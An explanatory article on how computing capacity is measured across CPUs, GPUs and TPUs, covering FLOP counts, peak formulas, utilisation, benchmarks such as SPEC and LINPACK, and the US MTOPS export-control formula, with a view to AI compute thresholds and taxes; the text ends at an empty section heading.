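# Measuring computing capacity across chip types for legal thresholds and taxes

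## What it means to measure computing capacity

Computing capacity is the amount of arithmetic that a machine can do in a given time, or that a job uses in total. Engineers state it as a count of operations, each a single addition or multiplication. Governments also use such counts. From 1991 the United States applied a performance formula to decide which computers needed an export licence. Since 2023, governments have used operation counts in AI laws to identify models for closer regulatory scrutiny. Proposals from 2026 would tax computing by the unit.

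Each of these schemes needs a number for computing capacity that works across chips with very different designs. The CPU (central processing unit) runs general software. The GPU (graphics processing unit) began as a chip for drawing images and now does most AI work. Google builds its TPU (tensor processing unit) for the matrix arithmetic of neural networks. No single natural scale fits all three, and this causes most of the later difficulties.

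### Rates and quantities

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, an addition or multiplication of numbers that the computer stores in a form like scientific notation. FLOP is a unit of quantity, while FLOP/s, or FLOP per second, is a unit of rate, like kilometres and kilometres per hour. People write "flops" for both, and dictionaries disagree about which one the word means.

Confusing FLOP with FLOP/s in a legal text would be a serious error. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), a paper on the use of operation counts in AI regulation, gives the example of the A100, an Nvidia data-centre GPU with a rate of 312 trillion FLOP/s. At that rate, one A100 performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week. A job of 10²⁰ FLOP would therefore take one A100 less than four days, while a machine with a rate of 10²⁰ FLOP/s would need about 320,000 A100s.

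The 312 trillion figure is the chip's peak performance, the highest rate it could reach if every arithmetic unit were busy in every cycle. Real jobs run at a lower rate, often much lower. The example assumes full speed all week, so it overstates the work the chip would do.

### The peak formula

Nobody has to switch a chip on to find its peak. The calculation needs only three facts about the design:

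peak performance = arithmetic units × operations per unit per cycle × clock speed

An arithmetic unit is a circuit that multiplies or adds. A cycle is one tick of the clock that synchronizes a chip's circuits. Clock speed is the number of cycles per second, so a chip running at 1 gigahertz (GHz) goes through a billion cycles each second.

The middle term depends on a convention. Most heavy numerical work consists of weighted sums, which are computed by repeatedly multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total. Many chips do both steps at once, in an operation called a multiply-accumulate, which the industry counts as two operations. UT Austin's course text *Unit 1.5.3 Counting flops* applies this rule to multiplying two lists of n numbers pair by pair and totaling the results, which takes n multiply-accumulates, or 2n flops. For much of the 1980s, specialists counted each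 multiply-and-add pair as one flop, until a standard textbook switched to two in 1989. If a legal definition doesn't specify which count to use, the same chip can have two capacity figures that differ by a factor of two.

Texas Instruments (2023) shows the whole calculation for a small chip that processes camera images. Its accelerator handles a grid of 32 by 32 multiply-accumulates on 8-bit whole numbers in each cycle. That makes 1,024 multiply-accumulates, or 2,048 operations, and at 1 GHz it comes to about 2 trillion operations per second. (The company writes "operations" and not FLOP because whole-number arithmetic is not floating-point.)

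Suppose two chips are rated at the same precision. The first is a CPU with 32 arithmetic units, each of which completes one multiply-accumulate per cycle at 5 GHz. The second is an accelerator, a chip for one kind of heavy arithmetic, with 20,000 units at 1 GHz.

- CPU: 32 × 2 × 5 billion = 0.32 trillion FLOP/s
- Accelerator: 20,000 × 2 × 1 billion = 40 trillion FLOP/s

The accelerator has a fifth of the clock speed and 125 times the peak.

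Long before AI chips, some processors with slower clocks could do more calculations per second than processors with faster ones. *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006), from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department office that runs export controls, uses an AMD Opteron and a Cray X1E supercomputer as examples. One Opteron core ran at 2.6 GHz and produced 2 results per cycle, which gives 5.2 billion FLOP/s. One Cray processor ran at 1.13 GHz but produced 16 results per cycle, which gives about 18 billion FLOP/s.

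Chip types differ in peak capacity because of their layout. A CPU devotes much of its area to circuits that fetch, predict and reorder instructions, because general software switches often between tasks, and this leaves room for relatively few arithmetic units. A GPU has thousands of simple arithmetic units and applies each instruction to many numbers at once. The core of a TPU is a large grid of multiply-accumulate units, with little circuitry for anything else. The peak formula counts arithmetic units but not flexibility, so a CPU will always score low on it, even though it can run a payroll system and a TPU cannot.

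### Precision, memory bandwidth and utilisation

Precision is the number of bits that a chip uses to store each number in a calculation, such as 64, 16, 8 or 4. Using fewer bits makes the numbers coarser, but the circuits are smaller and there is less data to move, so a chip can usually do more operations per second. One chip therefore has several peak speeds, depending on the precision. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026), using manufacturers' data sheets, lists the A100 at 312 trillion FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers and 156 trillion for 32-bit, and an older Nvidia card, the Quadro RTX 5000, at 89.2 trillion for both. The A100 is 3.5 times as fast as the older card at 16 bits and 1.75 times as fast at 32 bits. The 32-bit figures here come from a mode in which the chip shortens the numbers before it multiplies them, and strict 32-bit arithmetic is slower.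 Low precision is also why Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, prefer to rate AI chips in "operations" per second rather than "floating-point operations" per second.

Memory bandwidth is the amount of data a chip can move per second between its memory and its arithmetic units, which sit idle without data. *Energy-Aware Performance Characterization of Kokkos Kernels Across Precision Levels* (2026) states a rule engineers use, called the roofline model: a job's speed limit is the lower of the chip's peak and the chip's bandwidth multiplied by the number of operations the job does per byte of data. Suppose the invented accelerator can move 1 trillion bytes per second and the invented CPU 0.1 trillion. A job that does 10 operations per byte can then run at no more than 10 trillion FLOP/s on the accelerator, a quarter of its peak,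 while on the CPU it can reach the full 0.32 trillion. The accelerator's lead shrinks from 125 times to about 31. Doubling the accelerator's arithmetic units would double its rating but would not make this job any faster.

Utilisation is the share of peak performance that a real job achieves. For AI models the usual version is model FLOPs utilisation. As *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026) defines it, for GPUs and TPUs alike, one takes the FLOP/s that the model's own arithmetic accounts for and divides by the combined peak of all the chips. The results vary a great deal:

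| Training work | Chip | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| *Deep Ignorance* (2025) | Nvidia H100 | 56% |
| Llama 3.1, as *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) reports it | Nvidia H100 | 38–43% |
| *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), main training phase | Nvidia B300 | 21% |
| *EngGPT2* (2026), by phase | Nvidia A100 | 21%, 14% and 8% |

*The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) puts the range for the largest models at 40% to 70% of peak, which looks high compared with most of these results. The Beam result is the most relevant to legislators. A B300 has a peak of 2,250 trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits, so 21% is roughly 470 trillion. *Deep Ignorance* reports 558 trillion on the H100, which has a peak of 989 trillion. The B300's peak is therefore 2.3 times the H100's, but it did not do close to 2.3 times the work. This comparison is rough, because the models were different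 and the two results may use different counting methods (Beam's figure leaves out repeated calculations, for example).

Part of the gap is unavoidable. *Deep Ignorance* also compared its result with an estimate of the highest rate an H100 can sustain in matrix multiplication, 794.5 trillion FLOP/s, and utilisation on that basis rose to 70%.

### What a law can measure

A legal threshold or tax can apply to a chip, a cluster of connected chips, the training of a model, or use over time. A small project shows how the four relate. *Neurograf v1* (2026), a report on a family of Romanian language models, describes training five models on four H100s over 59.2 days.

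| Object | Unit | Figure for *Neurograf v1* |
|---|---|---|
| One chip | FLOP/s, at peak | 0.99 × 10¹⁵ |
| The cluster | FLOP/s, at peak | 3.96 × 10¹⁵ |
| The training | FLOP | 9.06 × 10²¹ |
| Use over time | chip-hours | 5,682 |

The four chips would have performed about 2.03 × 10²² FLOP if they had run at peak for the whole period. The developers' own total is 45% of that, so the chips' average utilisation was 45%.

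A chip is the simplest thing to rate, because its design fixes the rating. Rating a cluster also requires deciding where one machine stops and the next begins, and under the Bureau of Industry and Security's 2006 guide, the definition of a cluster affected the result far more than any detail of the arithmetic. A cluster of Opteron servers on an ordinary Ethernet network had the rating of its fastest single server, however many servers it contained. A Cray XT3 used the same kind of processor on a specially built network, so the exporter had to include all the processors in the total, 4,096 in one of the guide's examples.

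Training compute is the total computing used to train a model, so it describes a model rather than a machine. A rule that uses it must also define what the total includes. The *Neurograf* total covers five models, and applying a rule to each model separately would produce five smaller totals. Chip-hours avoid that question, and records of them often exist already because, as Sastry and colleagues note, cloud companies often bill customers by the chip-hour. But an A100 and a B300 do different amounts of computing in an hour, so chip-hours from different chips cannot simply be added together.

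The amount of text a job processes also doesn't correspond neatly to the size of the job. Language models read and write text in pieces called tokens. In training, the smallest *Neurograf* model, with 160 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), processed about 664,000 tokens per second, while the largest, with 6 billion, processed 45,000. Yet the smallest model used only about an eighth of the chips' peak computing speed.

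### Thresholds and tax bases

A legal threshold depends only on whether a developer's compute is above or below it. If a reporting duty begins at 10²⁵ FLOP, developers at twice and ten times that figure have the same duty, and a measurement error of 30% would not change it for either. Heim and Koessler rely on this when they say that the exact method for counting training compute is not critical, given that the compute in the largest training runs has been growing about fourfold a year. Their position is reasonable for a threshold, except for developers whose compute is close to it.

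It does not carry over to a tax. A tax base is the thing whose amount or value determines how much a taxpayer owes, so every unit matters. Under a tax of one dollar per 10¹⁸ FLOP, the *Neurograf* developers would owe about $9,100 by their own count, but about $20,300 for the same models if the tax office used chip-hours and peak performance. Either bill would halve if the tax office counted a multiply-accumulate as one operation instead of two.

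A single law can include both a threshold and a tax, and use a different measure for each. President Trump's proclamation *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (Federal Register, 2026) put a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips from 15 January 2026, with exemptions for many uses, including data centres in the United States. Its annex defines these chips by technical limits on processing performance and memory bandwidth. The tariff itself is ad valorem, a percentage of the price, so an importer owes $5,000 on a $20,000 chip and $7,500 on a $30,000 chip, whichever is faster. The alternative is a specific tax, which charges a fixed sum per physical unit. If that unit is an operation, the revenue depends on how the law defines an operation.

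### What a legal measure needs

The Bureau of Industry and Security's guide says a rating for export control must be easy to complete, independent of software, and open to government audit, and must give one number per computer. Heim and Koessler, writing about AI models eighteen years later, ask for much the same. Together, the lists suggest that a measure must be possible to calculate before sale or use, possible for others to check, and hard to game, and that it should mean the same thing on different chips.

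Peak performance does well on the first two counts. An exporter has to know a computer's rating before shipping it, and AMD (2026) publishes export-control ratings for its EPYC server CPUs, so a buyer or an official can look them up. Training compute is a little harder to determine, but developers can estimate it in advance from the size of the model and the amount of data. Achieved speed does worse because it depends on software. According to the bureau's guide, better compilers and tuning can double the performance of some applications, so two honest testers could report very different figures for the same machine.

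Outside checks are also inexact when utilisation is unknown. Heim and Koessler argue that cloud companies can verify how much computing a customer used without seeing the model or its data. This is true for chip-hours, but converting chip-hours into operations requires knowing the utilisation. Without it, the company's records give only an upper limit on the number of operations.

Heim and Koessler make a good case that training compute is hard to game, because a developer who uses less of it to stay under a threshold will, with the same methods, get a weaker model. They accept that better methods reduce the amount needed over time. Chip ratings are easier to game, because useful speed depends on things that the peak formula leaves out. Doubling the invented accelerator's memory bandwidth would make the earlier job run twice as fast but leave the rating at 40 trillion FLOP/s. A cruder trick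 is to sell a computer that speeds up after the customer pays the manufacturer an extra fee. The 2006 guide's answer is to rate the machine as shipped and recalculate after the upgrade.

No simple formula meets the last requirement, that the measure mean the same on different chips. The accelerator was worth 125 of the CPUs on paper but about 31 on a job with heavy data traffic, and another job would give another ratio. The bureau's guide acknowledges that no simple metric can account for such differences without benchmarks (standard tasks that testers run and time), and it describes the official rating as a "not to exceed" value. An official can use such a value to establish that a computer is too slow to cross a limit, but not to determine how far below its rating the computer will run.

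## Clock speed and early benchmarks, 1970s to 2005

Until the early 2000s, most buyers judged a personal computer by the clock speed of its CPU. The number was easy to find and compare, and for a while it was a fair guide. It is one of three things that determine how long a program takes:

running time = instructions × cycles per instruction ÷ clock speed

An instruction is one basic command, such as adding two numbers or fetching one from memory. A program of 3 billion instructions that average 2 clock cycles each takes 6 seconds at 1 GHz and 3 seconds at 2 GHz. If two chips share a design, the same program needs about the same number of instructions and cycles on both, so the chip with the faster clock usually runs it faster.

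Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, found that clock speed also correlates very highly with computing power over the long run. But computing power grew about 10% a year faster than clock speed between 1938 and 2006. At that rate, a legal limit set in megahertz would have allowed about 2.7 times as much computing after ten years.

### Work per cycle and the "megahertz myth"

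Much of the extra growth came from doing more work in each cycle. Designers built chips that could start several instructions at once, or run a later instruction while an earlier one waited for data. Henning (2000), in *SPEC CPU2000*, gives test results for several computers with Alpha processors, including two that ran at 500 MHz. Across 26 test programs, the newer of the two, the AlphaServer DS20, was between 1.5 and 4.9 times as fast as the Personal Workstation 500au. The DS20's chip could execute instructions out of order and keep eight requests for data in progress, compared with two for the older chip. The DS20 also had about five times the memory bandwidth.

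Designers can also raise the clock speed in ways that reduce the work done per cycle. A processor handles instructions in a pipeline, which works like an assembly line, with each instruction moving through one stage per cycle. Dividing the work into more, smaller stages makes each stage quicker, so the clock can run faster. But at a branch, where a program chooses between two paths, the processor guesses which path the program will take and starts on the instructions that follow. If the guess is wrong, it has to discard those instructions and refill the pipeline, which takes more cycles when there are more stages.

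Suppose one chip has a 10-stage pipeline and runs at 1 GHz, and another has a 20-stage pipeline and runs at 1.5 GHz. Each completes one instruction per cycle unless it guesses a branch wrongly, which happens once in every 50 instructions and adds as many cycles as the pipeline has stages. The average instruction takes 1.2 cycles on the 10-stage chip and 1.4 on the 20-stage chip, so they complete 833 million and 1,071 million instructions per second. The 20-stage chip's clock is 50% faster, but it completes only 29% more instructions per second.

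Intel's Pentium 4, launched in November 2000, had a 20-stage pipeline, about twice as long as the Pentium III's. On many programs it was slower than a Pentium III at the same clock speed, but it could reach much higher clock speeds, which buyers used to compare chips. Apple challenged this practice in a July 2001 presentation on what it called the "megahertz myth", in which an 867 MHz PowerPC G4 finished a set of Photoshop tasks ahead of a 1.7 GHz Pentium 4. That October AMD began selling the Athlon XP under model numbers instead of clock speeds. The Athlon XP 1800+ ran at 1.53 GHz, but its name encouraged buyers to compare it with a 1.8 GHz Pentium 4.

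Apple and AMD were right that clock speed was misleading. But each company designed its own comparison, and a different choice of programs could have given a different result.

### The end of rapid clock growth

Heat ended the competition to raise clock speeds. A chip's power consumption rises with its clock speed and with the square of its voltage, and a faster clock usually needs a higher voltage. Intel's Pentium 4 peaked at 3.8 GHz in November 2004, after the company cancelled a planned 4 GHz version. In 2005, Intel and AMD began selling desktop chips with two cores, each a complete processor.

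Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017), in *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?*, followed Intel's desktop chips through this change. Among the chips for which they had test scores, average clock speed rose by only about a quarter, from 2.38 GHz in 2000–2004 to 3.02 GHz in 2010–2013, while the average number of cores rose from one to three. On a test that runs several copies of a program at once, performance rose by an average of 29% a year from 2004 to 2013, or roughly tenfold. That was much slower than the 60% a year of the 1990s.

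Extra cores also made "speed" more ambiguous. A chip with four cores can run four separate programs at once, but it runs a single program faster only if the software can divide the work among the cores.

### MIPS, Whetstone, Dhrystone and LINPACK

Engineers had looked for a better measure than clock speed long before the Pentium 4. One early alternative was MIPS, or millions of instructions per second, which is the clock speed in megahertz divided by the average number of cycles per instruction. MIPS accounts for how many instructions a chip completes per cycle, but not for how many instructions a program needs, which differs between chip families.

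Suppose a program takes 100 million instructions on a chip with complex instructions and 180 million on a chip with simple ones. If the complex chip runs at 50 MIPS and the simple chip at 80, the complex chip finishes in 2 seconds and the simple chip in 2.25, even though the simple chip's rating is 60% higher. Dixit, in *Overview of the SPEC Benchmarks*, likens comparing MIPS ratings across such chips to comparing Latin and Greek.

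Manufacturers also quoted peak MIPS. Slater (1992), in the trade journal *Microprocessor Report*, gave the example of the SuperSPARC, which could start three instructions per cycle at 40 MHz and so had a peak of 120 MIPS. He warned that such a chip is not three times as fast as one that starts a single instruction per cycle, because instructions often wait for each other's results.

A benchmark gets around some of these problems by timing a program. Dixit and Sauer, in *Meaningful Indicators of System Performance*, describe the main ones:

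| Benchmark | What the computer runs | What the tester reports |
|---|---|---|
| Whetstone (1976) | Ten modules of numerical work, including arrays and trigonometric functions | Whetstones per second |
| Dhrystone (1984) | Whole-number and text operations, in a mix meant to resemble system software | Dhrystones per second, or "Dhrystone MIPS" |
| LINPACK (1976) | The solution of 100 linear equations in 100 unknowns | Millions of FLOP/s |
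| SPEC (1989) | A suite of programs, mostly real applications | Speed on each program relative to a reference machine, and an average |

Whetstone and Dhrystone are synthetic benchmarks, which Weicker's *An overview of common benchmarks* (1990) describes as programs written only for benchmarking that do no useful computation. Their scores can therefore depend on the compiler, the software that translates a programmer's code into instructions. If a compiler detects that nothing uses the result of a calculation, it can leave the calculation out, which raises the score. The mix of operations also reflects a particular kind of user. According to *Design of the Whetstone benchmark* (2023), Whetstone's mix came from scientific programs, which do more multiplication than most software.

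"Dhrystone MIPS" ratings also depended on which compiler had been used to test the VAX 11/780, a minicomputer from the late 1970s. Manufacturers customarily treated the VAX as a 1 MIPS machine, although Sauer puts its true rate at about half that, and divided a new machine's Dhrystone score by the VAX's. With a good compiler the VAX reached just under 1,800 Dhrystones per second, but some companies used figures as low as 1,400. A new machine that scored 18,000 could therefore be rated at either 10 or 13 MIPS.

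LINPACK is the closest of the four to the operation counts in today's AI laws. Solving 100 equations takes about 687,000 FLOP by the standard formula, so a computer that does it in a tenth of a second runs at 6.9 million FLOP/s. Unlike peak performance, this is a speed the machine reached, though only on one kind of problem. By the early 1990s the problem was also small enough to fit in many machines' caches (small, fast memories close to the processor), so the test was a poor measure of main memory. The TOP500 list of supercomputers uses a much larger version. The top speed on that list rose from 59.7 billion FLOP/s in June 1993 to 280,600 billion in November 2006, but Nordhaus thinks engineers had probably tuned the leading machines to the benchmark.

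### SPEC and the choice of programs

Four computer companies and a trade newspaper founded the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation, or SPEC, in 1988 to replace these tests with real applications. The first suite had ten programs, including a compiler and a circuit simulator. For each program, the tester divides the running time on a reference machine by the time on the machine under test to get a speed ratio. If the reference machine takes 500 seconds and the tested machine takes 50, the ratio is 10.

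SPEC calculates a single score as the geometric mean of the ratios, which for three programs is the cube root of their product. Henning's results for the 500au and another workstation, the AlphaStation 500/500, illustrate this. Both have the same model of processor at 500 MHz, but different memory systems. The scores are ratios multiplied by 100, so the reference machine scores 100 on every program.

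| Program | 500au | 500/500 |
|---|---|---|
| art (image recognition) | 205 | 263 |
| swim (shallow water modelling) | 192 | 151 |
| gcc (compiling C programs) | 146 | 135 |
| Geometric mean | 179 | 175 |

The 500au's geometric mean is the cube root of 205 × 192 × 146, or about 179, slightly ahead of the 500/500's. The order changes if gcc is replaced with mcf, a program from the suite that solves an optimization problem. The 500au scores 123 on mcf and the 500/500 scores 167, so the means become 169 and 188, and the 500/500 leads by 11%. Mcf benefits from the 500/500's larger cache, which is 8 megabytes compared with 2 on the 500au. The 500au has faster main memory, which helps it on swim.

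Dixit notes that the geometric mean gives each program the same weight, which prevents long programs from dominating the score. It also makes the comparison between two machines independent of the reference machine, because the reference times cancel out. But it doesn't measure how long a set of jobs will take. Suppose one computer runs two programs in 1 second and 100 seconds, and another takes 10 seconds for each. Both have a geometric mean of 10 seconds, but the first computer takes 101 seconds to run both programs and the second takes 20.

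Equal weights also have no economic basis. Nordhaus observes that SPEC's 2000 suite includes a calculation from quantum chromodynamics, a branch of particle physics, that few households would run. Weighting by economic importance would require data on how much each kind of computing is worth to users, and he found almost none.

SPEC also has to replace its programs as machines improve, and it retired its 2017 CPU suite in November 2026. According to ServeTheHome's *SPEC Consortium Releases SPEC CPU 2026 Benchmark Suite*, scores from the new suite are not directly comparable with the old ones, and SPEC has published no conversion factor. A law that set its limit using the 2017 suite would now need a new limit, and regulators would have to retest machines to choose it. The same would apply to MLPerf, a later suite for AI chips, whenever its tasks changed.

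### Tuning to the test

When sales depend on a benchmark, manufacturers have a reason to raise their scores even if other programs barely run faster. Slater reports that compiler writers found ways to speed up Dhrystone that had little effect on most other programs. A second version of the benchmark defeated some of these tricks, but in 1992 many companies still quoted results from the older version because they were higher.

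SPEC's first suite had a similar weakness. One of its programs, matrix300, did almost nothing except multiply matrices and spent 99% of its time on a single line of code. *The Difficulty with Kernel Benchmarks*, a textbook supplement, compares the results of two compilers on an IBM Powerstation 550. The improved compiler rearranged the multiplication so that the data stayed in the cache. This made matrix300 more than nine times as fast but had essentially no effect on eight of the other nine programs. The machine was then 730 times as fast as the reference VAX on matrix300, but only about 30 to 140 times as fast on the rest.

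A ninefold gain on one program raises the geometric mean of ten programs by about 25%, and that of the suite's six floating-point programs by about 44%. SPEC dropped matrix300 in 1992. IBM's top system scored 160.9 in floating point on the old suite and 93.6 on the new one, a decline that Slater attributes mainly to the removal of matrix300. IBM's press releases kept featuring a score from the old suite. Sun quoted only scores from the new suite. Slater praised Sun for this but noted that it had never gained as much from matrix300 as its competitors.

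The compiler technique in this case was legitimate and useful for other matrix programs. SPEC was harsher on an Intel compiler in 2024, when it marked more than 2,600 published results as invalid, according to Tom's Hardware's *Industry group invalidates 2,600 official Intel CPU benchmarks*. TechSpot's *Intel appears to have pulled a fast one on benchmark tests* says the program involved was xalancbmk and the compiler's changes were too narrow to benefit ordinary users. ServeTheHome's *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017* compares one of the affected results with a result from newer, faster Intel chips and a compiler without the optimization. The newer chips scored higher on nine of the ten programs but much lower on xalancbmk.

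Even permitted compiler settings can change scores considerably. SPEC has "base" rules, which require the same few compiler settings for all programs in a given language, and "peak" rules, which allow separate settings for each program. Henning reports that the program galgel ran 70% faster on the DS20 under the peak rules. A legal limit based on SPEC scores would therefore have to specify the compiler and its settings as well as the programs.

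Mashey (1995) wrote in *gcc as benchmark?* that benchmarks degrade over time because compiler writers make "frenzied efforts to crack them". He had spent years collecting benchmark results at the chip company MIPS Computer Systems. Export officials avoided this problem with MTOPS, a formula that counted theoretical operations and required no software, but it had the same weaknesses as other peak ratings.

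### What price statistics reveal

Government statisticians also had to measure computer performance, so that they could adjust price indexes for changes in quality. If a new computer costs as much as last year's model but is twice as fast, the price of computing has halved, and the index should reflect that. Any error in the performance measure carries over into the index, as it would into a tax per unit of computing.

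Nordhaus collected data on 253 devices, from mechanical calculators to the PCs of 2006. No single test covers them all, so he linked several: addition time for the oldest machines, then formulas that combined arithmetic speed with memory and word length, and finally modern benchmarks such as SPEC. He measured speed relative to a person with pencil and paper, who adds two five-digit numbers in 7 seconds and multiplies them in 80. To check whether errors had built up across the linked tests, he timed a 1.7 GHz Dell computer on a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications. By this direct test it was 470 billion times as fast as a person, which is close to the linked index's figure of 410 billion, given that the index spans more than a century.

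He estimates that computing power increased by a factor of about 2 trillion between 1850 and 2006, with almost all of the increase after 1945. Its inflation-adjusted price fell by about 44% a year from 1990 to 2002. The official US price index for personal computers fell by about 25% a year from 1990 to 2004. At those rates, the price after ten years would be about 1/300 of its starting level by his measure and 1/17 by the official one.

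Nordhaus attributes part of the gap to the official use of components instead of performance tests. In 1999 the Bureau of Labor Statistics designed a statistical model for adjusting PC prices. Clock speed was the model's only direct measure of performance, and its other variables included memory, disk size and features such as a DVD drive. But the official index covers more than computing. In late 2005 a Dell PC cost $809 and its processor $218, and the prices of the other parts had probably fallen more slowly.

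His choice of benchmark also mattered. From 1992 to 2002, computing power per dollar grew at a continuously compounded rate of 62% a year on his index and 52% a year on WorldBench, a test of everyday PC software. Over the decade, that difference compounds to a factor of 2.7, although the two series cover different machines.

Byrne and colleagues made a more direct comparison. They took Intel's list prices for desktop processors from 2000 to 2013 and matched 177 models to SPEC scores. For each pair of neighbouring years, they estimated how price varied with performance, and then how much less a chip of equal performance cost in the second year. They repeated the exercise with seven chip specifications in place of the SPEC score, including clock speed, the number of cores and the size of the cache. The table shows the average price change per year, using prices from each chip's first year on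 sale, alongside the official index for processors:

| Price measure | 2000–2004 | 2004–2009 | 2009–2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted with SPEC scores | −42% | −46% | −42% |
| Adjusted with chip specifications | −41% | −18% | −14% |
| Official producer price index | −48% | −26% | −6% |

The two adjustments gave almost the same results while clock speeds were still rising, but they diverged after 2004. By 2013, performance that had cost $100 in 2004 cost about 50 cents according to the SPEC-based index and about $20 according to the specification-based one. Although the specification model included the number of cores, it was not a good measure of performance because its estimate of chip quality still closely followed clock speed, which had stalled.

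The official index was inaccurate for a different reason. It tracked each model's price over time, and Intel had largely stopped cutting the list prices of older chips. New models offered more performance for the money, but the index didn't capture that.

Byrne and colleagues conclude that performance tests are the better basis for a price index, and their evidence is strong. The specification-based result would be right only if chips barely improved after 2004 or buyers cared little about speed. The exact rate is less certain. Manufacturers submit the SPEC scores, which reflect compilers as well as chips, so some of the measured improvement may come from tuning. But tuning would have to account for most of nine years of gains to close the gap between 50 cents and $20.

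## Export control formulas for computers, 1991 to 2006

In 1991 the US Commerce Department began using a formula called Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP) to decide which computers needed an export licence. The department wanted to keep the most powerful machines out of weapons programmes in countries such as China and Russia without holding up ordinary sales. CTP gives a computer's speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS).

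At first the limit affected few machines. Before the 1990s the world had only a few supercomputers, almost all American and rated in the low hundreds of MTOPS, according to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for the US Congress. In 1992 the department required a licence for any computer above 195 MTOPS. By 2002 the limit for sales to China and Russia was 190,000 MTOPS, almost a thousand times as high, and experts in government and industry agreed that the formula was out of date.

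### The MTOPS formula

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2006) replaced the formula for computers but printed it in full in the same rule, because some controls on microprocessors still used it. The formula rates each "computing element", typically one arithmetic circuit, and then combines the ratings.

The exporter starts with the element's rate, in millions of operations per second. An element that completes one operation per cycle at 1 GHz has a rate of 1,000. The next step adjusts this for precision, which the formula calls word length:

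theoretical performance = rate × (1/3 + bits ÷ 96)

The factor in brackets is 1 for 64-bit numbers, 2/3 for 32-bit numbers and 1/2 for 16-bit numbers. If an element can handle several number lengths, the exporter uses whichever gives the highest result.

To rate a whole computer, the exporter counts the fastest element in full and multiplies every other element by a discount:

CTP = TP₁ + C₂ × TP₂ + C₃ × TP₃ + …

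TP is the theoretical performance of each element and C is its discount, which depends on whether the elements share memory:

| Element | C with shared memory | C with separate memories |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd to 32nd | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 33rd to 64th | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 65th to 256th | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| 257th onwards | 0.75 | 0.30 |

The right-hand column assumes that the links between elements carry at least 20 megabytes per second. Slower links reduced the value in proportion, except for elements 2 to 12 if their rating was above 50 MTOPS.

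Take an invented chip that runs at 1 GHz and completes one addition and one multiplication of 64-bit numbers in each cycle. The formula treats it as two elements, one for each kind of operation, with a theoretical performance of 1,000 each. (This leaves out the chip's whole-number circuits, which could also count.)

- One chip: 1,000 + 0.75 × 1,000 = 1,750 MTOPS
- A server with 32 chips that share memory: 1,000 + 63 × 750 = 48,250 MTOPS
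- The same 32 chips with separate memories and fast links: 1,750 × (1 + 15 × 0.75 + 16 × 0.60) = about 38,200 MTOPS

In the last case, the exporter rates each chip, then discounts whole chips. The 17th chip contains the 33rd element, so the discount is 0.60 from that chip on.

Because of the word-length factor, a chip's rating could rise even if the chip got no better at scientific work. Suppose a new version of the invented chip can also do two 32-bit operations in place of each 64-bit one. Its rate doubles to 2,000 per element, which the word-length factor of 2/3 reduces to 1,333. The chip is now rated at 2,333 MTOPS, a third more than before, although its 64-bit speed is the same. By then, cheap processors for personal computers had gained such short-number modes for sound and video. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, counting these modes overstated some systems' scientific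 capability by up to a factor of two.

### How Congress took control of the limit

In January 1996 the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers. Exports to tier 1, which included Western Europe and Japan, needed no licence, while exports to tier 4 countries such as Iran and Libya were essentially banned. Most of the later argument concerned tier 3, which had 50 members, including China, India, Israel and Russia. Exports to tier 3 needed a licence for computers above 2,000 MTOPS if the buyer was military, or above 7,000 MTOPS if the buyer was civilian. Exporters had to work out which kind of buyer they had.

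Seventeen computers soon reached a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory illegally, according to *Export Controls* (1998), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress. An IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty and paid a fine of $8.5 million.

Congress responded in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 1998, which it passed in November 1997. The act required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. The Departments of Defense, Energy and State then had ten days to object, and if any of them did, the exporter needed a licence. Officials also had to visit each machine after delivery. These visits could confirm a computer's location, but GAO noted that they didn't establish how it was being used.

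The President could raise the limit only after sending Congress a report on whether foreign countries could supply computers at the new level, all the potential military uses of such computers, and how those uses would affect national security. A new level took effect six months after the report, a wait that Congress later cut to 60 days.

The limit for civilian buyers in tier 3 then rose quickly:

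| Date of change or announcement | Licence limit (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

Military buyers had a lower limit than civilian buyers until August 2000, when a single limit replaced both. The civilian limit doubled about every 15 months over the six years.

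The government based each increase on the computers that manufacturers were about to sell in large numbers. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) explains the August 2000 limit. The fastest mass-market processor was then rated at between 3,000 and 4,000 MTOPS, so a single chip already exceeded the 2,000 in the 1998 act. A 6,100 MTOPS chip was due that autumn, and a computer with four of them would reach about 24,000. Officials expected eight-processor computers rated at 26,000 to be widely available in early 2001, so they set the limit at 28,000. By 2004, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson, most new desktop computers were rated at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS. Under the 1996 limit, many of these would have needed a licence for export to a civilian buyer in China.

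Officials sometimes forgot to update a limit. One regulation required 30 days' notice to Congress before certain sales to military and police buyers in countries that supported terrorism, but exempted computers of up to 500 MTOPS. After 1998 the exemption covered nothing, because the controls it referred to began at 2,000 MTOPS. The Bureau of Industry and Security admits that officials repeatedly overlooked this limit when they raised the others, and they removed it in 2006.

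### The Stanford study and GAO's criticism

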